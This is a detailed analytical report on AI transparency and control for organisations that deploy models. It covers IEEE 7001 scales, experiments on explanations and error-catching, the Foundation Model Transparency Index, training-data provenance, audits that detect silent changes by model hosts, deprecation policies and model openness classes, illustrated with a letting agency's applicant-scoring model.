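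IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from an international association of engineers, is one attempt to fill the gap. IEEE (2022) lists it as active, approved in December 2021 and published in March 2022. It covers both robots and software, and sets a separate transparency scale from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who drafted the standard, give shortened versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots, in *IEEE P7001*. The wording in the published standard may differ.

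| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A function that explains the robot's last action | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
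| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels build on each other, but the users' levels do not, so a robot could be able to explain its last action yet have no manual. Winfield and colleagues try the scales on an imaginary robot teddy bear, which reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public, and level 2 for everyone else. The result for investigators assumes the manufacturer has added a data log, which an earlier risk assessment had recommended. Manufacturers can also use the scales to set targets before building a robot. For an imaginary hospital cleaning robot, Winfield and colleagues set the target for investigators at level 3 and argue that it need not be higher because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

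A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one audience. Winfield and colleagues therefore call a bare claim of compliance misleading and want suppliers to report all five results. The letting agency should ask for them, but it would also have to decide which audience its applicants belong to. The clerks are clearly users. The applicants seem closer to the general public, whose levels first require the system to identify itself as a machine and then add warnings and information about the data it collects. An assessor who classed them as the general public could give the system a good rating even though it never tells an applicant why she was refused.

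The standard requires information to be honest, but it tests each level only by checking whether the feature is present and does not measure how people use it. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can make people over-confident in a model, and list this among the problems they faced in drafting the standard.

### Do people catch more errors?

An explanation can help someone predict a model's output without helping them judge whether the output is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) makes this distinction and argues that the second ability is the one people need when deciding whether to trust an answer. Experiments that plant wrong outputs are the strictest test, because an explanation can pass every check of whether it matches the model and still not help people spot the model's mistakes.

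Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four such experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Some could see the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. Most of the flats were ordinary, but one had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it badly because its formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms.

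In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its predictions for ordinary flats no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. People who saw a formula also corrected the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom flat less. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result. Converting the reported test statistics gives a modest effect of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

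The other two experiments suggest why. In the third, 1,000 people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, with 800 people, seeing the formula again made them worse at correcting the model, but not when a message warned them that the flat was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the flat's odd features. The letting agency could similarly have clerks judge each application before they see the score, and could flag forms with unusual combinations of answers.

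The researchers used the formula themselves when they chose the three-bathroom flat, because they could see from the coefficient for bathrooms that the model would overprice it. They had time to study the model, while the participants were working through a series of flats. Experiments on error-catching mostly measure whether people overrule individual bad scores, which protects one applicant at a time. They may therefore understate how much sooner a readable model can help an analyst find a faulty rule and get it fixed for everyone.

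Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect professionals from a biased model. They showed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure to 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

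| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model, predictions only | +2.9 |
| Standard model, predictions and explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model, predictions only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, predictions and explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points, or about a fifth, of the loss from the biased model (the figures in the table are rounded), with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Chance could account for all of this recovery. But the result does not show that the explanations were useless, because the interval extends from a slight worsening to a recovery of almost two-thirds of the loss.

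The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which made the bias visible. An image explanation of this kind shows which part of an X-ray affected the prediction, but a busy clinician must still work out whether that part should have mattered.

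### Why explanations sometimes help

Explanations helped workers catch defects in an experiment at a Siemens electronics factory. Senoner and colleagues asked workers to find defects in photographs of products. Each worker assessed 200 photographs, for a total of 9,600 assessments. All the workers saw the AI's quality scores for the products, and some also saw heatmaps of where defects might be. Those with heatmaps were more accurate and no slower. The team ran a similar experiment with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions on X-rays.

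Two trials from 2026 tested explanations written by a language model. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI's answer was wrong on four questions out of ten. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of the problems were too hard for the participants to solve, and half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw an argument for the answer, and others saw arguments for and against it.

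| Trial | Wrong outputs people rejected without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, Senoner and colleagues | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists, Senoner and colleagues | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Logic questions, Cohen and colleagues | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Exam problems, argument for the answer, Palod and colleagues | 45.8% | 42.0% |
| Exam problems, arguments for and against, Palod and colleagues | 45.8% | 53.1% |

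In the logic trial, a rejection counted only if the person also chose the right answer.

This pattern probably depends on how easily people could check what they were shown. The factory workers had a photograph of a faultless product beside the one they were inspecting, so a heatmap showed them where to compare the two. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's lungs without the suspected lesion. A logic question contains everything needed to test the argument. *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites Fok and Weld, who similarly argue that explanations rarely make people and AI perform better together than either does alone, because they don't help people verify the answer.

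Other results from Cohen and colleagues fit this account. They also gave people visual puzzles that involved finding the missing panel of a pattern. In a study of 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation. In a second study, people who read a written explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's mistakes on the puzzles, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probability the AI gave each option, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

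The success with logic questions calls for some caution because each group had only 20 people. Even with explanations, participants failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. But they got 72.5% of the questions right and were the only group to beat the AI's 60%. Explanations written by human experts helped less than those written by the language model.

Palod and colleagues' results are weaker than their headline claim. They conclude that one-sided explanations and written reasoning increase "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. By that measure, though, people who saw no explanation did worst, at 47.3%, compared with 43.9% for those who saw a one-sided argument and 41.9% for those who saw the full reasoning. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers from 60.4% to 74.0% and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. Only the two-sided version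 made people accept more correct answers and clearly fewer wrong ones. With 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, a difference of seven points could easily be chance, so the benefit of two-sided explanations is promising but not yet established.

An explanation can improve people's average accuracy while making them worse at catching errors, as happened with the radiologists. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to X-rays with and without lesions, rose from 79.1% to 83.8% because they followed the AI more often when it was right (82.1% of the time, up from 72.4%). *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites this experiment as evidence that explanations help people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. The explanations did help the factory workers do this, but they led the radiologists to overrule fewer of the wrong predictions.

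This matters when a fault is concentrated in one group. Suppose the heatmaps affected letting clerks as they did radiologists, raising the share of correct scores they follow by 9.7 percentage points and lowering the share of wrong scores they overrule by 6.9 points. If the model is right about 80% of applicants, the clerks make about 6.4 more correct decisions per 100. If it is right about only 30% of first-time renters, they make about 1.9 fewer correct decisions per 100 in that group. The explanations could therefore improve the agency's overall accuracy while making the empty-box fault more harmful.

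Results across medical research are similarly mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. Often the prediction itself provides most of the benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The AI's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Explanations added no significant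 improvement, and their effect varied between clinicians.

Explanations also help some people. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* tested members of the public on radiology reports. When their first answer and the AI's were both wrong, they shifted to the correct answer after seeing the AI's explanation. The paper suggests that explanations can lead people to reflect on their own decisions. By contrast, in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on the AI mostly when it was wrong, and did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

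Giving people evidence to check may work better than giving them an argument. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) studied people using a language model to check facts. The evidence behind the AI's answer mattered most to them, with or without an explanation, and they engaged with sources much more when the evidence appeared beside the answer than when they had to follow a link. They found explanations useful mainly as signs of where the AI might be unreliable. For a letting clerk, the equivalent would be to see the part of the form where the applicant says this is her first tenancy, beside a note that the empty landlord box lowered her score.

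The agency could test such a display before relying on it by having clerks judge old applications with known outcomes, including some that the model scored wrongly, and showing the reasons to half of the clerks. It should count the wrong scores that clerks reject separately from the right scores they accept, and include enough first-time renters to see whether the results differ for them. Detecting an improvement as large as the one in the logic trial would require about 91 judgments of wrong scores in each group, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two error rates. The agency would need somewhat more because one clerk's judgments tend to resemble each other.

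## How is the documentation of models and training data scored?

The best-known score for AI documentation is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives large developers one point for each of 100 disclosures they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and reported an average of 41, down from 58 in 2024. Most of that fall comes from a change in which companies it scored. The total is a reasonable measure of how much a developer tells the public, but a deployer will usually learn more from which points the developer earned.

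### From datasheets to system cards

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet explaining why people made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. That year, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document describing a trained model, its intended uses and its test results. With both documents, staff at a letting agency could look up which rental records their scoring model was trained on and how often it was wrong about first-time renters.

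Neither document covers the finished product, which may add instructions, filters and other software to the model. Meta later argued for "system-level transparency" because risk depends on how the data, model and product fit together. *Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat (2025), divides the contents of the resulting system cards into four groups: the system's purpose, details of the model and data, test results, and known limitations. The main addition is safety testing. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 includes evaluations by outside organisations.

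Many developers publish a model card or technical report. These documents can be very long but often leave out basic facts. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares 28 cards from nine developers, lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. But Wan and colleagues found that six of the 13 companies earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

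Smaller developers leave different gaps in their documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing needs, but more than 80% had nothing on interpretability.

### How the index works

Researchers from Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. It has 34 "upstream" indicators about what went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 "downstream" indicators about how people use it and how the developer monitors that use. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what earns the point, and an example of a good answer. Each is worth one point, with no partial credit. IBM, for example, scored 95, with 34 upstream points, 28 for the model and 33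 downstream.

For the 2025 edition, the team asked 23 companies to each fill in a report on their flagship model, and seven did. The team wrote reports for six others that it considered too important to leave out, using public documents that the researchers and an AI agent had found. It did not score the other ten. One of these said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

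Two researchers then scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. That is about 11 disagreements per company, so a gap of two or three points between companies means little.

The companies had a week to respond to their first scores, and many corrected or added to their disclosures. This raised scores by almost 10 points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work it puts into the exercise. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the rest averaged 25. Some of this gap probably exists because secretive companies are less likely to take part. On six indicators that anyone can look up, such as whether the weights are open, the companies that wrote reports still averaged more, at 4.6 points against 3.5.

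### Three of IBM's answers

The *IBM Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, lists IBM's answers for its Granite models alongside the scoring rules.

One indicator is the size of the training data. The developer must state it in a suitable unit, to at least one significant figure, and separately for each type of data, such as text or images. IBM reported using 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and received the point.

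The scoring also covers how the developer pays for licensed data. IBM named four suppliers and said it pays three of them a licence fee. Its contract with the fourth, Webhose, forbids it from disclosing the terms. IBM still got the point because the rules accept a contractual ban on disclosure as an answer.

A third indicator concerns the people who write or label data for the model. The developer has to disclose their pay, the main countries they work in and the protections they have. IBM earned this point, and the points for two related indicators, by saying it had acquired no new data of this kind. It earned two more by saying that it does not train Granite on customers' prompts. These disclosures are useful, since a deployer may care a great deal about what happens to its prompts. But a developer that does use these kinds of data has to disclose much more to earn the same five points.

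In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, a developer earns a point for its methods of acquiring data only if it says which of several methods it used, such as crawling the web, licensing data or generating it with other models. OpenAI quoted the system card for its o3 model, which describes "diverse datasets, including" information "publicly available" on the internet, information from partners, and information from users and trainers. The scorers gave this no point because the exact methods were unclear. The description hints at several methods, but "including" leaves room for others, and "publicly available" does not tell a reader whether OpenAI crawled the web or downloaded an existing dataset. OpenAI did get a point for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it.

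### The 2025 results

Wan and colleagues classed a company as business-focused if it offered developers direct access to its flagship model but had no consumer app, and as consumer-focused if it offered only a consumer app.

| Company | Main customers | Wrote its own report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Businesses | Yes | 95 |
| Writer | Businesses | Yes | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Businesses | Yes | 66 |
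| Anthropic | Both | No | 46 |
| Google | Both | Yes | 41 |
| Amazon | Businesses | Yes | 39 |
| OpenAI | Both | Yes | 35 |
| DeepSeek | Both | No | 32 |
| Meta | Consumers | Yes | 31 |
| Alibaba | Both | No | 26 |
| Mistral | Both | No | 18 |
| Midjourney | Consumers | No | 14 |
| xAI | Both | No | 14 |

The four business-focused companies averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for those that served both markets and 23 for the two consumer companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on a model's risks when they build it into their own products. All four business-focused companies also wrote their own reports, which could explain some of the gap. But among the seven companies that did so, the business-focused ones still averaged 68 and the other three 36. Amazon is an exception, with a score slightly below Google's, so we can't assume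 that a supplier is transparent because it sells to businesses.

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their data, such as size, languages and subject matter. On average they earned 15% of the points for these, and eight companies earned none. They averaged 25% for how much people use the model and for what purposes, 26% for computing power, 29% for the model's impact and 31% for how they acquired data. They did much better on subjects that customers or lawyers would expect a company to cover, such as acceptable-use policies, for which they averaged 69%.

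Some of the gaps directly affect deployers. All but one of the companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four published risk test results at release. None disclosed how much the training data overlaps with the test questions, so a customer can't tell how far a good result reflects memorised answers. Every company published a change log, but at least six did not explain how they number versions and retire old ones, so an agency that wanted to keep one version in place while it checked a repair would have to ask those companies for this information.

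Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from naming their data sources. Google argues that exact computing figures, combined with a model's size and architecture, could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. IBM and Writer publish such figures and have stayed in business. But outsiders believe that the developers who disclose the least about their computing power used the most of it, and those developers may have more to lose.

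### Did companies become less transparent?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's summary of its results, leads with the fall in the average score from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The 2024 average covered 14 companies, only nine of which were in the 2025 edition. Among eight of those nine, the average fell from 52.9 to 47.1. The score of the ninth, AI21 Labs, fell by less than ten points. Lower scores among companies in both editions therefore account for only about a third of the 17-point fall.

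The rest of the drop comes from the change in which companies were scored. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points, while the five that left must have averaged more than 60 in 2024. This change would have lowered the average even if no company's own score had fallen.

The six-point fall is also hard to interpret because the team rewrote the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were altered, and nine stayed the same. Many became stricter. A developer used to earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. A few became easier because companies now have to name only their five largest data sources of each kind. Two of the nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral, also stopped writing their own reports.

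The average also hides large gains and losses by individual companies. IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16, while Meta's fell by 29 and Mistral's by 37.

Specific cases of developers releasing less are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure in 2025. The test for that indicator had barely changed from the wording in Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024). OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. Mistral's 2025 flagship did not have open weights, although its previous one did. Several important developers did become more secretive, but the evidence does not support a 17-point fall across the industry.

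The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The website still showed the 2025 edition as the latest in July 2026, and no newer one seems to have appeared since. The 2025 scores apply to models such as o3 and Claude 4, which their developers have since replaced several times.

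Wan and colleagues expected data disclosure to improve because EU law now requires a public summary of training data. Open-weights models showed little sign of this by August 2026, when Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable releases. None came with the full description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### What the total leaves out

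A developer earns a point for making a sufficiently specific public statement, whether or not the statement is accurate. IBM reported that it trained one Granite model on 768 chips over 120 days, using 832,102 chip-hours. But 768 chips running continuously would use that many chip-hours in about 45 days, and in 120 days they would use about 2.2 million. Pauses in training or chips that joined late may explain the difference, but IBM earned its points without having to explain it. The figures are also for Granite 3.0, while IBM's flagship model in the index is Granite 3.3.

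The total also does not measure safety. A developer can earn a point for publishing test results and lose it for withholding them, whether or not the results show its model to be safe. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a similar completeness score for reports of AI tests, warns of "safetywashing", where developers present complete paperwork as proof that the testing was good.

The index also doesn't cover information a customer can get under contract. Amazon acknowledged that it does not publish the information for 33 indicators, and Anthropic described the information for 27 as proprietary. A large customer might see some of it under a confidentiality agreement. A small letting agency probably has less bargaining power, so it may get little beyond the public record.

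Equal weights cause a further problem, because a developer gets the same single point for disclosing how much water it used in training as for disclosing whether it tested the model's risks before release. Companies with similar totals may therefore have disclosed quite different things. Google and Amazon were two points apart but differed on 18 indicators. Of the two, only Amazon named the outside organisations it hired to test its model's risks, and only Google described how outside researchers could get free use of its model. The agency would care more about the outside testing, but each disclosure adds one point to the total.

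### Standard questions or the reader's questions?

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that a company should first ask who will read a report and what they have to decide. Investors need to know about financial risks, governments about effects on society, and researchers about safety. A benchmark result might help a customer choose a model but mean little to an investor. Allison-Hope and Wallace borrow a test from financial reporting, under which information is "material" if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the reader's decision. Both have a stake in the matter. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted its own disclosure recommendations and is a client of Allison-Hope's.

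The letting agency, for example, could read all 100 of a developer's answers without learning whether the training data included enough first-time renters, because no indicator requires the developer to disclose this. It would learn how the developer organises its staff, but that is unlikely to affect which model the agency chooses.

But developers who decide what is material can leave out awkward facts. With a fixed list, anyone can see what is missing. OpenAI's report has "Not disclosed" beside many data indicators, which is more informative than a well-written system card that omits the subject. A fixed list also lets readers notice when a company withdraws information, as AI21 Labs did with the size of its data.

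The two approaches overlap. Allison-Hope and Wallace also want standard topics and formats so that readers can compare companies, and the index's team has already changed its list to make the answers more useful. The approaches differ mainly in who chooses the questions. Some schemes fix the questions but let companies decide how to answer. In OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), for example, the company answers a common questionnaire in its own words.

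It seems best to keep a common public list and let each audience choose which answers to count. The agency could ignore water use, count the indicators on data, versions and risk testing, and ask the developer its own question about first-time renters. The list would still need regular revision, because any fixed list can leave out something important. For example, the index's data indicators do not require developers to say when they collected their data.

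### What a useful training-data record contains

Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe provenance as a record of where data came from and everything that happened to it, including when each step happened and which person or process was responsible. A useful record for the letting agency's scoring model would cover at least six things.

| Part of the record | What the developer should state | What the agency could learn from it |
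|---|---|---|
| Sources | Every dataset, supplier and web crawler, with its share of the total | Whether the data covers tenants like its own |
| Licences | The terms for each source and any limits on use | Whether a legal dispute could make the model unavailable |
| Collection dates | When people gathered the data and what period it describes | Whether the unpaid rent dates from a year of heavy job losses |
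| Filtering | Each rule for removing data, and how much it removed | Whether some kinds of applicant disappeared |
| Labelling | Who labelled the data, and under what instructions | Whether "unpaid" means a week late or never paid |
| Data made by other models | Which models produced it, and for what purpose | Whether it could contain another model's mistakes |

IBM's answers show how specific such a record can be. IBM named its five largest public datasets and the five models that generated its synthetic data, including models from Mistral and Microsoft. It also listed eight data processing steps and gave thresholds for some of them. For example, one filter removes documents that are more than 90% bullet points. IBM did not have to say how much data each step removed, though that can be the most useful information.

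Suppose the agency's developer started with 10,000 past applications from first-time renters, of whom 9,000 paid their rent and 1,000 did not. Landlords reported every unpaid debt but seldom reported that a tenant had paid, so 8,500 of the 9,000 who paid have no recorded outcome. The developer then removes all applications without an outcome, which looks like ordinary data cleaning. That leaves 500 first-time renters who paid and 1,000 who did not. The share who failed to pay has risen from 10% to 67%, and a model trained on the remaining data will treat an empty landlord box as a strong sign that an applicant won't pay.

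The agency would need to know the filtering rule and how many applications from first-time renters it removed. A list of sources, the final size of the dataset, or a sentence about "rigorous filtering", the phrase in OpenAI's o3 system card, would not provide this information.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues also recommend storing a cryptographic hash of the data at each stage. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. An auditor can recompute the hash to check that nobody has altered the file since the developer recorded the original hash, but can't use it to judge whether the data was good.

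Much of this is possible even when the data is confidential. *Position* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for fairness tests of generative models, suggests that developers who can't release their data should publish summary statistics about it and about the people who rated it. In the example, the developer could expose the problem by publishing a count of first-time renters before and after each filter, without revealing any tenant's application.

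## How can control over a model and its data be graded?

A deployer's control over a model depends mainly on who runs it. An organisation that rents a model can't examine its weights or prevent the supplier from changing it. One that runs its own copy can do both, but may still be unable to trace the model's training data. The deployer needs to grade its control over data separately, and to test whether its staff can overrule or stop the system in practice.

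### A ladder of arrangements

Suppose the letting agency wants a language model to assess applications. It could rent one from a host, a company that runs models on its own machines and lets customers use them over the internet. It could fine-tune the rented model, which means training it further on the agency's own examples. It could also download an open-weights model or build its own.

| Arrangement | Inspect | Freeze | Change | Roll back | Retrain | Stop |
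|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, changes without notice | No | No | Instructions only | No | No | Yes |
| Hosted, fixed version | No | Until the host retires it | Instructions only | To versions the host still offers | No | Yes |
| Hosted, fine-tuned by the deployer | Fine-tuning data only | Until the host retires the original model | By more fine-tuning | To versions the host still offers | Fine-tuning stage only | Yes |
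| Open weights, run by the deployer | Weights but not training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Further training only | Yes |
| Open weights with data and training code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough computing power | Yes |
| Built in-house | Yes, if records exist | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the deployer kept old versions | Yes | Yes |

"Instructions" are the text the agency sends with each application. "Stop" means ending the agency's own use of the model. Every arrangement allows this, but it is only practical if the agency's clerks can take over the work.

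A deployer gains the most control by running the model itself, because nobody else can then alter or withdraw its copy. An agency that rents an open-weights model from a host has no more day-to-day control than it would with any other hosted model, though it can download the weights or switch hosts if the service gets worse.

The ladder is only a rough ranking. If the agency's one engineer built a model in-house and left without keeping records, the agency may have less control over it than over a well-documented open model. It is better to record the six answers separately and count a power only if someone has used it, for example by rolling back to an old version and timing the process.

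### Do hosted models change without notice?

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave early evidence of how much an update can change a model. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. Both had improved on some tasks and become worse on others, and GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. OpenAI had openly labelled these as different versions, so the results don't show that a supposedly fixed version had changed.

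In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked whether hosts were running the models they advertised. A host might store a model's numbers less precisely to save money, or misconfigure the model. The test collects several answers to the same prompts from the host and from a reference copy, then counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, the two models probably differ.

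When the test was applied to 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 did not match the weights Meta had released. At a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce one or two such results. Some hosted versions were further from Meta's model than a different model would have been.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes over time. They sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour, over a period of more than four months. They asked each for a single token, along with the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its likeliest tokens. Then they compared each day's figures with the next day's:

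S = average over all tokens of | mean log probability before − mean log probability after |

If one token's mean moves from −0.5 to −0.9 and another's from −2.0 to −1.8, S is (0.4 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.3. The team reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and far outside that model's usual variation. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the audit would have missed many smaller changes.

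The audit found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten hosts, or about 0.86 a year for each model tracked. It found none in OpenAI's 19 models. Open-weights models accounted for 34 of the suspected changes, partly because they made up most of the audit, but also because they changed more often. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, whose tracked models seem to have been closed, averaged about one change per model every four years, compared with about one per model every year at the other hosts.

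The audit couldn't show what had changed. New hardware or software can shift the probabilities without any change to the model, and some shifts may not matter to customers. Chauvin and colleagues asked four hosts about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

A host can also change a model's behaviour by changing its standing instructions. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of Grok on the social network X. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

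More recent work suggests the problem continues. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5 in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed when the test was repeated two months later under the same model name. OpenAI can point that name at a newer version, so a deployer who uses it is on the lowest rung of the ladder. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test from Gao and colleagues to unofficial resellers. At one reseller, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers statistically different from those of OpenAI's own service.

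Some resellers might send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which makes the substitution harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest hosts also alter outputs through undocumented settings, and looks instead for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model under any normal settings. *AgentProv* (2026) tests models that use software tools by checking which tool they pick in set situations. It detected the substitution in all 630 model pairs it tried.

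The agency could run a simpler check by submitting the same 50 old applications every morning and comparing the results. It would first need to know how much the answers vary by chance. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the same version gave different answers on repeated runs 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. At those rates, between one and four of the 50 answers would change from day to day even if the model had not.

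### How long does a fixed version last?

A fixed version protects the agency from updates only until the host retires it. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. An early 2026 version of the page lists the earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after its release. Claude Haiku 3 got the minimum 60 days' notice, from 19 February to 20 April 2026.

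OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows six months' notice for several image models, with a planned shutdown date of 1 December 2026. DigitalOcean, which hosts other companies' models, gives 14 days' notice.

Sixty days may not be enough to test a replacement. If the agency can label 100 cases a month for each model, it will have about 200 for each by the deadline. By the sample-size formula used earlier, 200 cases per model are enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to about 8%, but not a rise to 4%. An agency that has kept old applications with known outcomes can avoid this problem, because it can run them all through the new model in an afternoon.

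Resellers can withdraw a model before its developer does. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* scheduled the removal of Claude Opus 4 for 1 May, while Anthropic kept the model available until 15 June, according to Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*. The Snowflake notice also covered two of OpenAI's open-weights models. Customers who had downloaded those models could keep using them, but requests for them through Snowflake would fail.

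The terms can also be confusing. At OpenAI, a "deprecated" model still works but has an announced retirement date, while at DigitalOcean it is no longer available. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer asks whether the shutdown of a dated version of GPT-5 mini on 10 December 2026 will also affect the undated name. If the agency switched to the undated name to keep its service running, it would lose its fixed version.

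Fine-tuning does not remove this dependence. *Deprecation notice*, another forum post, warns that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano would stop working in three months, although customers could still train new ones. The agency would keep its training examples but would have to fine-tune and test another model.

### Two ways to grade openness

Two public schemes grade what developers release, which largely determines what a deployer can do with its own copy of a model. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides a complete release into 17 components and sorts models into three classes. *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), slides by a co-chair of the group behind the framework, lists what each class allows.

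| Class | What the developer releases | What a deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | The model's design and final weights, a technical report, test results, and cards describing the model and data | Run, modify and share the model |
| II, Open Tooling | Also the code for training, testing and running the model, and the test data | Check the developer's test results and study the training process |
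| I, Open Science | Also the training data, the code that processed it, a research paper, and copies of the model from during training | Audit the whole process and train a similar model |

To enter a class, a model must have every component that class requires, and nearly all of those components must have a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. Training data is an exception, since Class I accepts datasets under any licence or none. Developers classify their own models, and White and colleagues rely on other people to report false claims.

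The first model to reach Class I was Aquila-VL-2B, which answers questions about images, according to LF AI & Data, the foundation that hosts the framework. BAAI, a Chinese research institute, released the model's weights, its code and a dataset of about 40 million image-text pairs. But the language part is Alibaba's Qwen2.5, according to BAAI's *Aquila-VL-2B* page, and Alibaba has not published the data it trained Qwen on. A deployer could repeat BAAI's training but could not trace a fault that began in Qwen. The top class therefore doesn't guarantee control over everything that went into a model.

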